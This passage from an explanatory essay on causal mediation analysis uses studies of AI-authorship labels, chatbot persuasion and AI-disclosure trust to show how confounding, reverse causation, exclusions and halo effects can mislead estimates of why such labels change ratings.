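A researcher who hasn't measured U runs the usual regressions. Because the label is random, they correctly find a = −1 and a total effect of −0.5. To estimate b, the regression compares raters in the same condition. Within a condition, the belief has a variance of 2 (1 from U and 1 from noise) and a covariance of 1 with the rating, since U is all they share. The estimates are therefore b = 1/2, ab = −0.5, and c′ = −0.5 − (−0.5) = 0. Baron and Kenny would call this perfect mediation, but the belief has no effect on the rating, and the label's entire effect is direct.

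The regression estimates b = 0.5 because people who like AI score high on both questions. It estimates c′ as zero even though the label directly lowers ratings by half a point. Without the label, the average answer to the check is 4, and raters who give that answer have an average liking for AI of 0. With the label, the average answer is 3, and raters who still answer 4 have an average liking of 0.5. Their extra liking raises their ratings by half a point, which cancels the label's direct effect. By holding the belief constant, the regression compares two groups that differ in U, even though the experiment randomized the label.

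None of the usual checks would catch this. The belief has the same slope in both conditions, so adding an interaction term would give k = 0. With 400 raters, the 95% confidence interval for ab would run from about −0.66 to −0.34, well below zero. Swapping the belief and the rating in the model to see which order fits better would not help either, since both orders fit these data equally well.

More flexible software has the same weakness. *MediPFN* (Bo and Hu, 2026) adapts a neural network trained on many data tables to estimate natural indirect effects without assuming linear relationships. It produces confidence intervals 59 times faster than the bootstrap in matched comparisons. But the method assumes sequential ignorability, so an unmeasured common cause like U still biases its estimates.

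A health platform that made this mistake would predict from b = 0.5 that a one-point increase in how careful patients think the check was would raise ratings by half a point. It could then spend money hiring doctors and advertising their work, and ratings would not change.

### When the label changes a second belief

A researcher who had thought of U could have measured it before the study and included it in X. That remedy isn't available when the label itself changes the common cause.

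This is likely to happen often with AI labels. In Todasco and Cesare's study, readers thought that stories with a human label had taken far longer to write. Someone who thinks nobody put effort into a text may infer that nobody checked it, and may also rate it lower for the lack of effort alone. If the researcher leaves out the belief about effort, it would then confound the relationship between the belief about checking and the rating, just as U did.

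Measuring it brings a different difficulty, even if the measurement is perfect. Suppose that labelled raters give advice a 6 if they believe in both the effort and the check, and a 4 otherwise. The beliefs are distributed like this:

| | Without the label | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Believe in both effort and check | 60% | 20% |
| Believe in effort only | 0% | 20% |
| Believe in check only | 0% | 10% |
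| Believe in neither | 40% | 50% |

The average rating with the label is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 4 = 4.4. To find the indirect effect through checking, we need the average rating if labelled raters kept the belief about effort they hold with the label but had the belief about checking they would hold without it. Without the label, raters believe in the check exactly when they believe in the effort. So the rating would be 6 only for raters who would believe in the effort both with and without the label.

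Nobody knows how many such raters there are. In the group without the label, 60% believe in the effort, compared with 40% in the group with it. But these are different people, so the share who would believe in it both with and without the label could be anything from 0% to 40%.

| Would believe in the effort in both conditions | Average of Y(1, M(0)) | Indirect effect through checking |
|---|---|---|
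| 40% | 4.80 | −0.40 |
| 24% | 4.48 | −0.08 |
| 0% | 4.00 | +0.40 |

The top row is right if the label never makes anyone start believing in the effort. The middle row is right if a rater's belief with the label is unrelated to their belief without it. The bottom row requires the label to flip every rater's belief, which is hard to imagine. All three rows fit the same data, and even an experiment that set both beliefs couldn't distinguish them.

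Choosing the top row, though it may seem natural, means assuming that nobody's belief rises, which the study didn't test. That assumption gives a single answer here only because the belief is yes or no. On a scale from 0 to 10, it would still leave many possible pairings.

Imai and colleagues therefore require that the belief assumption hold after adjusting only for pre-label traits. When the treatment affects a confounder, natural effects can't be recovered without further assumptions, even if the researcher observes that confounder. Tchetgen Tchetgen and Shpitser credit this general result to Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, who proved it in 2005.

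Researchers can get around the problem by making further assumptions. If every relationship is linear, with the same slope for every rater, they can control for effort when estimating b, leave it out when estimating a, and multiply the two. (Including effort in both equations would remove the part of the indirect effect that runs from the label through effort to checking.) The estimate depends on these assumptions because the data alone can't identify the indirect effect. Robins proposed assuming instead that, for each rater, the label's direct effect is the same whatever they believe about checking. This also yields an estimate, but Imai and colleagues quote a description of the assumption as "very restrictive and unrealistic".

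A researcher can also ask an easier question. *Balancing Weights for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2025) explains that, under suitable assumptions, data on two mediators in a known order can identify effects involving both, though not generally the effect through the later one alone. In a rating study, the researcher could report how much of the label's effect runs through beliefs about effort and checking together. They could also estimate the effect through the belief about effort, since a belief about checking that comes afterwards doesn't confound it. Finally, they can report a range, as in the table above. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) reviews formulas for this range when the second belief has been measured.

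### How much confounding would it take?

Nobody can show that the belief assumption holds, so Imai and colleagues propose a *sensitivity analysis*, which estimates how badly the assumption would have to fail before the conclusion changed. Their analysis uses one number, ρ (rho), the correlation between e₁, the unexplained part of the belief, and e₃, the unexplained part of the rating in the equation that includes both label and belief. If sequential ignorability holds, ρ is 0. A trait that raises both e₁ and e₃ makes ρ positive, and a trait that raises one and lowers the other makes ρ negative.

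It would be convenient to read ρ off the fitted regressions, but least squares forces the fitted residuals to be uncorrelated whatever the true value is. In the false-mediation example the software would report a correlation of exactly 0 when the real one is 0.5. The researcher has to try out values instead. For each one, the indirect effect is

(aσ₂/σ₁) × [ρ̃ − ρ√((1 − ρ̃²)/(1 − ρ²))].

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the belief and the rating within a condition, and ρ̃ is the correlation between them within a condition. All three can be estimated from the data. In the false-mediation example, a = −1, both standard deviations are √2, and ρ̃ = 0.5, so:

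| Assumed ρ | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | −0.77 | +0.27 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.23 | −0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 |
| 0.7 | +0.35 | −0.85 |

The row for ρ = 0 gives the estimates from the usual regressions, and the row for ρ = 0.5 gives the true values. The indirect effect is always zero when ρ equals ρ̃. If the belief has no effect on ratings, a confounder must produce all of the correlation between them, so ρ must equal the correlation in the data, ρ̃.

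The threshold is easier to judge in terms of the confounder's strength. ρ² is the confounder's share of the unexplained variation in the belief multiplied by its share of the unexplained variation in the rating. In the example, U accounts for half of each, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 = 0.5². Liking for AI does matter that much in the example, though many readers would doubt that it could. A high threshold means that only a strong confounder could have produced the result, but it doesn't rule one out.

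Imai and colleagues also prove that if ρ could be anything between −1 and 1, the indirect effect could be any number. Narrowing down the effect from the data therefore requires limiting ρ to a narrower range.

### The Klan experiment under test

Nelson, Clawson and Oxley's experiment with newscasts about a Ku Klux Klan rally is an example of such an analysis with real people. The researchers randomized which newscast the 136 students saw, but only measured how much importance the students attached to public order.

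Imai and colleagues assume sequential ignorability and no interaction, and estimate that the public-order newscast lowered tolerance for the Klan by 0.51 points through concern for public order (95% confidence interval −0.97 to −0.05), almost all of the estimated total effect of −0.54. When they allow for an interaction, the estimated indirect effect is −0.57 under the free-speech newscast and −0.45 under the public-order one, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24).

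The indirect effect would be zero only if ρ were as low as −0.68. Its confidence interval includes zero when ρ is between −0.79 and −0.49. Imai and colleagues worry most about confounding by political ideology. Conservative students may care more about public order and, in some cases, be more sympathetic to groups like the Klan. That would make ρ positive, so the true indirect effect would be more negative than the estimate, and the conclusion would stand.

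Other traits could push the other way. A student who dislikes unrest of any kind might care more about order and also be less tolerant of a Klan rally, whichever newscast they saw. To explain away the whole effect, such a trait would have to account for at least 46% of the unexplained variation in concern for order and at least 46% of that in tolerance, because the two shares must multiply to 0.68², or 0.46. (The article gives a lower limit of 27.7%, but that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.53, not −0.68.) This is a lot for one trait, although several related attitudes together might come closer.

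The finding looks fairly robust so far, but the analysis depends on linear equations. In an appendix, Imai and colleagues drop these equations and split the responses into high and low at the median. Within each newscast group, they then let students with high and low concern for order differ in the mix of ways they would respond. If the share of any one response type differs between these students by as little as about 2 percentage points (0.019 or 0.022, depending on the newscast), we can no longer tell from the data whether the indirect effect is negative.

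The two thresholds aren't directly comparable, because they are on different scales and turning a seven-point answer into a yes or no discards information. But the result from the same 136 students looks robust when the model assumes linear relationships and very fragile when it doesn't. Imai and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent strength may come from the form of the equations rather than the evidence. A reader told only that the effect holds unless ρ is below −0.68 wouldn't know about this possibility.

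### Bounds with two dials

More recent work tries to drop the linear equations without ending up with bounds too wide to be useful. Ohnishi and Li (2026), in *Sensitivity analysis for causal mediation*, object that ρ needs a full model of both mediator and outcome and squeezes all confounding into one number, when it might be stronger for some people, or at some levels of belief, than others. They use two limits, which the researcher chooses:

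- k is the largest share of the leftover variation in the outcome that the confounder may account for. Leftover variation is what remains after taking the mediator and the measured traits into account.
- g limits how closely the confounder goes with the mediator. If g is 1.25, no type of person can be more than 1.25 times as common among those with a given belief as among comparable people in the same condition.

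For each condition, the error from confounding is then at most √(k(g − 1)) times the standard deviation of the leftover variation. If g is 1, there is no confounding and the usual estimate stands. The bound is *sharp*, meaning that for given limits at a given level of the mediator, some confounder would produce an error exactly that large, so tightening the bound requires more assumptions.

Ohnishi and Li try this on another framing experiment, in which 265 people read news about immigration. The treatment was a negative story about Latino immigrants, the mediator was negative emotion, and the outcome was how much harm people expected from more immigration, on a scale from 2 to 8. Under the usual assumptions, the indirect effect is about 0.59. The leftover standard deviation is about 1.47, so with k = 0.25 and g = 1.25 the error could be about 1.47 × √0.0625 = 0.37 in each condition. The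 two errors could total 0.74, more than the estimated indirect effect.

At g = 1.1, the lower bound stays above zero if k is 0.25 but not if it is 0.5 or 1. By g = 1.25, it is below zero for all three values of k. A modest tendency for, say, anxious people to report more negative emotion and to expect more harm could therefore account for the result in the worst case. This is a demanding test because it assumes the most damaging form of confounding at every level of the mediator, so failing it doesn't mean that emotion had no effect.

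This lets two researchers who disagree about a confounder each state a k and a g and see what each choice implies. Researchers can get the leftover variation from the data, but not k or g. Ohnishi and Li say that researchers should report the full range before any average that depends on their own guesses. *Causal sensitivity analyses for indirect and spillover mediation effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) extends the method to a trial of chronic pain care, where the pain of other patients with the same provider may also matter. There too, plausible confounding between pain and disability could change the split between direct and indirect effects.

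In studies of AI ratings, most of the likely confounders would exaggerate the indirect effect. Liking for AI, trust in the platform and a habit of giving high scores would all tend to raise both the belief that someone checked the text and the rating. They make b too large, so if the label weakens that belief, the indirect effect looks more negative than it is. In the Klan study, the most obvious confounder worked in the opposite direction.

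### How often researchers check

In 2022, *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* reported over 100,000 citations of Baron and Kenny's article. Most users of the method seem to pay much less attention to its assumptions than to its regressions. Stuart and colleagues reviewed published work in 2021 and stated their main result in the title, *Assumptions Not Often Assessed or Satisfied in Published Mediation Analyses in Psychology and Psychiatry*.

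*A Systematic Review of the Reporting Quality of Observational Studies* examined 50 health studies that used mediation analysis, most often with psychological or behavioural mediators. In 64% of them, the researchers measured the mediator and the outcome at the same time, so the timing does not establish that the mediator came first.

Randomization may even encourage researchers to overlook confounders. They don't need to control for participants' traits to get an unbiased total effect from an ordinary randomized experiment, so they may not measure any. They then can't adjust for those traits in the mediation analysis.

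### What careful measurement can rescue

In the false-mediation example, the researcher could have asked raters about their liking for AI (U) before showing them anything. If the researcher had measured U perfectly, adding it to the rating equation would have given the true values, b = 0 and c′ = −0.5.

Real questionnaires are less exact. If 80% of the variation in raters' answers reflected their actual liking for AI, as with a good set of questions, b would fall from 0.5 to 0.17 and the false indirect effect from −0.5 to −0.17, which removes two-thirds of the error. If only half of it did, as with a single rough question, b would fall only to 0.33, which removes a third. Raters have to answer these questions before they see the label, because the label might change their answers. Liking for AI would then be another variable that the label affects, like the belief about effort.

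Controls and sensitivity analysis are also more useful together. With the 80% measure included, the remaining indirect effect would vanish at ρ = 0.17 instead of 0.5. The estimate is smaller, and much less confounding could explain what is left, so a careful researcher would hesitate to claim mediation. If the belief did raise ratings, part of b would remain however well the researcher measured liking for AI. A b that stays large after good controls is therefore better evidence than the same b without them, but only against the confounders the researcher measured.

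A rating study could easily collect the most useful measures in advance: each rater's opinion of AI, knowledge of the subject, and score for an unlabelled practice text, which would show how generous the rater is in general. These measured traits also help researchers judge how much unmeasured ones could matter. If opinion of AI accounts for 5% of the unexplained variation in both belief and rating, a researcher can reasonably doubt that some forgotten trait accounts for 50%.

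*Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a guide for applied researchers, acknowledges that mediation generally needs more assumptions than an ordinary estimate of an effect, but recommends testing how robust the findings are rather than giving up the method. Imai and colleagues take a similar view, because competing theories often predict the same total effect and differ only in how it comes about. A researcher who wants to know why an "AI-generated" label lowers ratings faces this problem. Even an experiment that tries to change the belief directly requires assuming that it changes nothing else.

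Measuring traits in advance helps much less when the label also changes a second belief. It can remove the confounding that comes from raters' settled attitudes, but the label still changes their beliefs about effort, competence and checking at the same time. A researcher can then estimate the combined effect of those beliefs, or give a range for the effect of the one that matters most.

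## Beliefs that raters report themselves

The simplest way to find out which of several beliefs explains an effect is to ask people about each one, and researchers usually do this in the same short questionnaire that records the outcome. The outcome may then have influenced the reported beliefs, and the answers may reflect things other than those beliefs. Both problems can arise even without unmeasured confounders.

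### A debate about COVID-19

In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs not because of but despite being perceived as AI*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. Each participant described a related conspiracy theory they believed. Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.0 condensed it to one sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The study kept only people whose initial rating was 50 or higher.

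Participants then spent three rounds debating the same model, which was instructed to weaken their belief. One group knew they were debating an AI. Another was told to expect a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and the researchers added backstories and artificial delays to make this convincing. The model reworded its replies in a human-like tone for both groups, so that the style of argument would not differ between the groups. A control group chatted with the model about their experiences with the fire department.

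The outcome is persuasion, not a quality score. A person can admire an argument without changing their mind, so a belief that affects persuasion might not affect ratings of medical advice or short stories. The analysis still has the same structure, with a label, a reported belief about the source, and an outcome that the belief might explain.

Average confidence fell by 7.06 points with the AI label and rose by 0.82 points in the control group. With the human label it fell by 5.88 points more than with the AI label (95% confidence interval 2.58 to 9.17), so the human label reduced confidence nearly twice as much. Ballot and colleagues had predicted the opposite because they expected people to see a machine as neutral and to feel less pushed around or embarrassed when it corrected them.

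To explain the gap, they ran a *parallel mediation* analysis, which puts several mediators into the outcome equation together. Each mediator's coefficient then measures how the outcome varies with that mediator among people who gave the same answers about the others. The mediators, all measured on scales from 1 to 7, were the partner's perceived neutrality, the threat to the participant's freedom to decide, and the threat to their "face", or self-image.

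| Perception | Difference with human label | Final confidence per extra point | Indirect effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality | +0.68 | −5.65 | −3.86 (−5.91 to −2.14) |
| Threat to freedom | −0.47 | +1.60 | −0.75 (−1.87 to 0.02) |
| Threat to face | about −0.3 | −0.77 | +0.26 (−0.28 to 1.11) |

A negative indirect effect means that persuasion was greater with the human label. Only the interval for neutrality excludes zero. Taken at face value, the estimate implies that perceived neutrality accounts for about two-thirds of the 5.88-point gap.

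### The belief may follow the outcome

Participants answered the questions about neutrality after the debate, in the same questionnaire as their final confidence rating. One question asked whether the partner's position was "rooted in an objective analysis of the issue". Someone who has just accepted that position is more likely to agree than someone who still rejects it. Persuasion could therefore have raised perceived neutrality, which would be *reverse causation*, where the supposed outcome affects the supposed mediator.

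A simplified calculation that leaves out the two threats shows how much this could matter. Suppose that perceived neutrality has no influence on persuasion, and that the human label lowers confidence by 5.88 points for some other reason. Suppose also that the label directly raises perceived neutrality by 0.53 points, and that every ten points of lost confidence make a participant rate their partner 0.25 points more neutral.

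The effect sizes in the study imply standard deviations of about 19.6 for the change in confidence and 1.31 for neutrality. The usual regressions would then give a = 0.53 + 0.025 × 5.88 = 0.68 and b = −5.6, and so an indirect effect of −3.8. This is almost exactly the published result, even though the true indirect effect is zero.

But reverse causation can't easily explain why the label changed perceived neutrality. The gap in neutrality was 0.52 standard deviations, while the gap in confidence was only 0.30. If the label had affected neutrality only by persuading people, the neutrality gap should have been smaller than the confidence gap, unless the confidence question was extremely noisy. So the human label probably made the partner seem more neutral by some other route. It is more doubtful that seeming neutral made the partner more persuasive.

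Ballot and colleagues raise this doubt about a related measure. Among people with the AI label, those who thought more highly of AI as a discussion partner had changed their minds more (a correlation of 0.33). They ask whether a low opinion of AI weakened the debate's effect, or whether people marked the AI down because it had argued against something they deeply believed. The same question applies to neutrality. They also point out that the student, journalist and trainee social worker may have looked unusually impartial, rather than the AI especially biased.

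In a separate study, *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) warned some people before a conversation that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest warning cut persuasion by 28%. This makes the neutrality explanation more believable, but it doesn't show how much of the 5.88 points in the COVID-19 debates was due to neutrality.

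Asking participants about neutrality after the partner's first message would help, because few would have changed their minds by then. The question might make them more alert to bias, so an experimenter would want to ask only a random half.

### Who is left after the exclusions

Ballot and colleagues excluded 87 participants in the human-label group who expressed doubts about having talked to a human. This removed about a third of those otherwise eligible and left 182 people in the group. Nobody in the AI-label group could be excluded for this reason, because the AI label was true.

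Suppose the AI-label and human-label groups each start with 60 trusting people and 60 wary ones. A debate lowers the confidence of trusting people by 12 points and that of wary people by 2, whatever the label, so the label has no effect. The average drop in the AI-label group is 7 points. In the human-label group, the researcher excludes 40 wary people who doubt the label. The average drop for the other 80 is (60 × 12 + 20 × 2)/80 = 9.5 points, so the human label appears to add 2.5 points of persuasion.

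Excluding raters who doubted the human label undoes the balance that randomization created between the two groups. The AI-label group still contains people who would have doubted a human label, and the researcher can't identify and remove them because they never saw one.

Ballot and colleagues found no significant differences in initial confidence, age or education between the people they excluded and those who stayed. The groups differed in gender, but the gap between the labels remained after controlling for it. They acknowledge that they could compare only demographics and initial confidence, and that removing the doubters may have left the most gullible people in the sample. Age and education are poor substitutes for gullibility, the trait that matters most here.

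The published averages give some idea of how much the exclusions could matter. Among people assigned to the human label, confidence fell by an average of 12.9 points in the 182 who stayed. If the other 87 had not changed their minds, the average drop for the whole group would be 8.8 points, and the gap between the labels would shrink from 5.9 points to 1.7. If the debate had persuaded those 87 as much as the average person with the AI label, the gap would be 4.0 points. The gap would disappear only if the debate had raised their confidence by about 5 points on average. So selection probably didn't produce the whole gap, but it could have produced a large part of it.

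The mediation analysis has the same weakness. People who suspect a deception are unlikely to call their partner unbiased, so excluding them may have raised average neutrality in the human-label group. Randomization therefore no longer ensures that the 0.68-point difference in neutrality accurately estimates the label's effect, although this is normally the most reliable estimate in a mediation analysis.

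Doubt can also be a reaction to the treatment. *Gaining masculine power through guns?*, a study of how threats to masculinity affect men's attitudes to guns, gave some men false feedback on a test. Men whose masculinity the feedback threatened were more likely to be suspicious, perhaps because questioning the result was a way to defend themselves. Similarly, some people who disliked losing an argument about COVID-19 may have decided that their opponent was a bot. If so, the exclusions removed people partly because the debate had failed to persuade them.

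An earlier experiment with much the same method found no significant effect of the label. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had 955 people debate a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief with GPT-4o. They described GPT-4o as either an AI or an "expert", and varied whether it wrote in a human-like tone. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs.

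A statistical comparison favoured a model without the label, the tone or any of their interactions by about 518,000 to 1. Because the comparison tested all these terms together, the figure doesn't give the odds against an effect of the label alone.

In the "expert" group, 45% later wrote about their partner in terms that clearly implied a human, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. Boissin and colleagues kept those who suspected an AI in their main analysis. They found no difference with or without them, and warned that any analysis based on what people thought after the treatment could be misleading.

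People also dropped out more often in the "expert" condition (47.5%) than in the AI condition (42.7%), which can unbalance the groups in the same way as an exclusion. The result held in a repeat analysis that, to account for this, assumed nobody who left had changed their mind.

Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more for health, which is personal, and that people had become warier of chatbots by the time of their study. Both suggestions are plausible, but neither experiment tested them. The human's status doesn't seem to be the reason, since an expert should persuade people at least as well as a student. Because the studies disagree, the gap that the neutrality analysis tries to explain may appear only with some topics, or only among people who believe the human label.

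### Putting beliefs in order

Beliefs can also influence each other, and some researchers try to estimate a sequence of them. In *serial mediation*, the treatment changes one belief, which changes another, which then changes the outcome. The indirect effect through the sequence is the product of the slopes along it.

A series of studies on trust led to one such analysis. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports thirteen experiments in which people trusted someone less if that person disclosed using AI. The experiments therefore measured trust in the user of the AI, such as a professor or an investment fund, and not in the AI's output. They had more than 5,000 participants in total, according to *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025). Trust fell by 16% when students learned that a professor had used AI for grading, and by 20% when clients learned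 that a graphic designer had used it. Trust still fell when the disclosure added that a human had reviewed the AI's work.

In three of the thirteen experiments, Schilke and Reimann traced the drop in trust to lower perceived legitimacy, the sense that someone's conduct is proper and acceptable. Their next paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides legitimacy into three beliefs about the person: that they work in the usual way (typicality), that they are dedicated to the job (commitment), and that they are genuine (authenticity). In the proposed sequence, typicality comes first because people notice quickly and effortlessly that something is unusual. This prompts slower judgments about commitment and authenticity, which then lower trust.

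To test the sequence, Schilke and Reimann asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Some learned that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, while the others saw only a loading symbol. Participants rated the director's typicality, authenticity and commitment, and then how much they trusted him. Average trust was 2.38 with the disclosure and 2.81 without it (d = 0.46, p = 0.03). The serial mediation results matched the prediction, and a supplementary experiment with the same design produced the same pattern.

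The three beliefs overlap heavily. When Schilke and Reimann analysed each one separately, the indirect effects were −0.37 for typicality, −0.52 for authenticity and −0.63 for commitment. The total effect was −0.43, so the three indirect effects add up to about three and a half times the total drop.

When one model included all three beliefs side by side, the coefficient of typicality on trust was close to zero (0.02, p = 0.71). Schilke and Reimann read this as a sign that typicality affects trust through the other two beliefs. But the coefficient would also be near zero if typicality came after the other two in the causal order and had no effect on trust.

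To see this, leave out authenticity and suppose that disclosure lowers both typicality and commitment by 1 point. Within each condition, both beliefs have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. Each point of commitment raises trust by half a point, and typicality has no further effect. Two different orders fit these facts:

| | Typicality comes first | Commitment comes first |
|---|---|---|
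| Disclosure directly lowers | typicality by 1, commitment by 0.4 | commitment by 1, typicality by 0.4 |
| One point of the earlier belief adds | 0.6 to commitment | 0.6 to typicality |
| Effect on trust that passes through typicality | −0.3 | 0 |
| Total effect on trust | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The two models imply the same averages, spreads and correlations. Fit statistics depend only on those quantities, so they can't show which order is right, even with a larger sample. Yet typicality mediates 60% of the effect in one model and none of it in the other. It is also possible that neither belief affects the other, and that some general reaction to the director shapes both.

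Schilke and Reimann say that their design doesn't identify the order of the mediators, and that identifying it would take an experiment that changes each belief separately. The order matters for their suggestion that employers could soften the loss of trust by presenting AI use as normal. This should work if the belief about typicality comes first, but it would probably change very little if people call the director's methods unusual only because they already think him lazy.

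Asking about the beliefs in the predicted order doesn't solve this, because people may form all of them before they reach the first question. Asking about the beliefs before the outcome avoids one problem in the COVID-19 study, where participants might have adjusted their view of the partner to match a rating they had just given. But people who have just called the director uncommitted and inauthentic may feel they should also report low trust to be consistent.

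### Noise, halos and latent variables

Random error in measuring a single mediator makes its effect look too small. With several mediators, error can also make one mediator's effect look like another's.

Suppose that each extra point of belief that a human checked a text raises its rating by 1 point, while the belief that someone put effort into it has no effect of its own. Both beliefs have a standard deviation of 1 within each condition, and their correlation is 0.7. The researcher measures the effort belief perfectly, but half of the variance in the answers about checking is noise. A regression with both measures would give coefficients of 0.34 for checking and 0.46 for effort, when the true values are 1 and 0. The effort coefficient is above zero because the effort belief is correlated with the part of the checking belief that the noisy answers miss.

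Researchers often report *Cronbach's alpha*, which uses the agreement between a scale's questions to estimate how much of the variation in its scores is not random. In the COVID-19 study, alpha was 0.76 for neutrality, 0.89 for threat to face and 0.94 for threat to freedom. Neutrality had the largest indirect effect even though its scale was the noisiest, so random error is unlikely to explain that result.

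A *halo effect* is harder to detect. It occurs when an overall impression influences the answers to questions about separate things. A participant who is disgusted that a director used ChatGPT to dismiss someone might give him low marks for everything, without any distinct belief about his commitment. Unlike random noise, this makes the answers correlate more strongly, so b is usually too large. A high alpha doesn't rule out a halo effect, because the answers to five questions will also agree closely if the same disgust influences them all. The alphas for typicality, commitment and authenticity in the warehouse study were 0.95 or 0.96.

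Schilke and Reimann checked whether participants distinguished between the concepts. A factor analysis, which groups questions by how their answers correlate, sorted the questions into the four intended scales. This shows that participants didn't treat all the questions as the same. But the analysis used a method that keeps the factors uncorrelated, so it couldn't show how much a general impression linked them.

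The wording of a question can also produce overlap. In a preliminary study, Schilke and Reimann interviewed people in writing about a manager who had used ChatGPT to screen job applicants. They gave participants a definition of moral legitimacy as doing what is right and sincere, then asked how the manager might have violated it. The answers were mostly about authenticity, a subject that the word "sincere" made hard to avoid.

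A common remedy for noisy questions is a *structural equation model with latent variables*. It treats the belief as something nobody observes directly, which affects the answers to several questions:

answerⱼ = λⱼ × belief + errorⱼ

Here j numbers the questions, and the loading λⱼ is how strongly question j reflects the belief. If the errors are independent, the answers correlate only because they reflect the same belief. The model can then use those correlations to separate the belief from the errors, and estimate the mediation equations for the belief itself instead of the raw score.

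This corrects the bias from random error. For neutrality in the COVID-19 debates, a rough correction that ignores the other mediators would divide the slope of −5.65 by 0.76, giving −7.4. The indirect effect would grow from −3.86 to about −5.1. The corrected figure is probably closer to the truth if neutrality causes persuasion, but if persuasion causes people to report neutrality, the true indirect effect is zero and the correction moves the estimate further from zero.

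Varacca (2024), in *Latently Mediating*, develops a version for questionnaires with ordered answers, such as "disagree" and "strongly disagree". It treats the mediator and the outcome as latent and carries the uncertainty about them into the final estimates. Varacca still assumes sequential ignorability, and adds a sensitivity analysis in case it fails. Varacca suggests this assumption may be less of a problem when the questionnaire soon follows the treatment, since other influences have less time to appear. This is only a little reassuring for AI labels, because a single word can change several beliefs within seconds.

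Latent variables don't remove a halo either. A latent variable meant to represent a belief captures whatever the answers to a scale's questions have in common, including the effect of a general impression. A researcher can add another latent variable for that impression, but must then decide how much of the overlap between scales to attribute to it. People who think a director is uncommitted might reasonably trust him less, and the correlations don't show how much of the overlap comes from such reasoning rather than from the halo.

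### Does agreement across studies help?

An experiment's weaknesses may matter just as much when many other experiments point to the same mediator. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Raj, Berg and Seamans ran 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 people, who read a piece of creative writing and were told that either a person or an AI had written it. The AI label lowered evaluations by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school. The penalty appeared even for prize-winning short stories by human authors.

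The experiments tested many possible mediators, and perceived authenticity was the most consistent. Eight of the 16 experiments measured it, and it appeared to mediate the penalty in all eight. It still predicted evaluations after Raj and colleagues controlled for the other mediators they had measured. They chose it as their main explanation partly for this consistency and partly because it could apply to many kinds of writing.

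One of the eight experiments shows how easily a mediator could pass the test. It had 2,753 participants, and for stories told in the third person the AI label lowered enjoyment by 0.237 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Raj and colleagues then controlled for one perception at a time:

| Perception controlled for | Effect of AI label that remains | Share "explained" |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | +0.303 | 228% |
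| Authenticity | +0.004 | 102% |
| Humanness | −0.015 | 94% |
| Emotional response | −0.023 | 90% |
| Meaningfulness | −0.046 | 81% |
| Profundity | −0.078 | 67% |
| Worth | −0.105 | 56% |
| Quality of the story told | −0.111 | 53% |

Together, the eight perceptions "explain" more than seven times the penalty. Several of them are hardly beliefs about the author. Calling a story moving, meaningful and profound is very close to saying "I enjoyed it", and emotional response had a correlation of 0.71 with enjoyment. If the label makes people enjoy a story less, for whatever reason, it will probably lower these answers too.

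By this measure, effort looks like the strongest mediator, ahead of authenticity. The AI label lowered perceived effort by 1.23 points and perceived authenticity by 0.44. With effort held constant, the label appears to raise enjoyment. This might be because readers are impressed by what an AI can do once they set effort aside, or because the regression compares different kinds of people. A reader who sees the AI label and still reports great effort may be someone who gives high marks to everything.

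Pooling experiments reduces chance error and makes it unlikely that the result depends on one odd story. Since every experiment randomized the label, the pooled penalty is solid evidence that the label lowers evaluations. But if a halo effect inflates the link between authenticity and enjoyment by a similar amount in every questionnaire, the average of that link over eight experiments will be just as inflated, with a narrower interval. Agreement is more informative when the studies have different weaknesses, for example if some measure the belief before the story and others infer it from behaviour.

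Another experiment in the series tried to change a belief before people read the story. Some of its 1,526 participants first read an article about the impressive emotional abilities of AI, which had raised people's opinion of those abilities in a pretest, and others read one about quantum computing. The AI penalty did not differ significantly between the two groups (p = 0.58). In several later experiments in the series, however, the penalty was no longer significant once the regression controlled for perceived emotional ability, as would be expected if that belief fully explained the penalty. A single article may have changed the belief too little, or readers may have accepted that AI in general can handle emotion while doubting that it had done so in this story. The belief may also never have had the effect that the regressions suggested.

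## Experiments that change the belief

Raj and colleagues tried to change a belief, rather than ask about it, by using an article about the emotional abilities of AI. If participants are randomly assigned to receive such information, confounders such as liking for AI can't create a false link between belief and rating. However, it is difficult to change one belief without changing anything else.

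### Telling raters what they would otherwise guess

Acharya, Blackwell and Sen proposed a design of this kind that Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call potentially promising. The experimenter randomizes the treatment and separately randomizes whether each person also learns the fact they might otherwise infer from it. For example, people who read that a nominee to the US Supreme Court is black may guess that the nominee is a Democrat. By also telling some participants the nominee's party, the experimenter can measure how much race matters when people know the party.

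For the medical advice that a human may or may not have checked, the full design has six groups. If raters believe the information, the average ratings in the earlier yes-or-no example would be:

| Information about checking | No label | Label | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 3.6 | −1.3 |
| "A human checked this text" | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| "Nobody checked this text" | 4 | 3 | −1 |

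The top row gives the total effect, and the other two give controlled direct effects. The eliminated effect is the total effect minus a controlled direct effect. It is −1.3 − 0 = −1.3 with the belief fixed at "checked", and −1.3 − (−1) = −0.3 with the belief fixed at "not checked".

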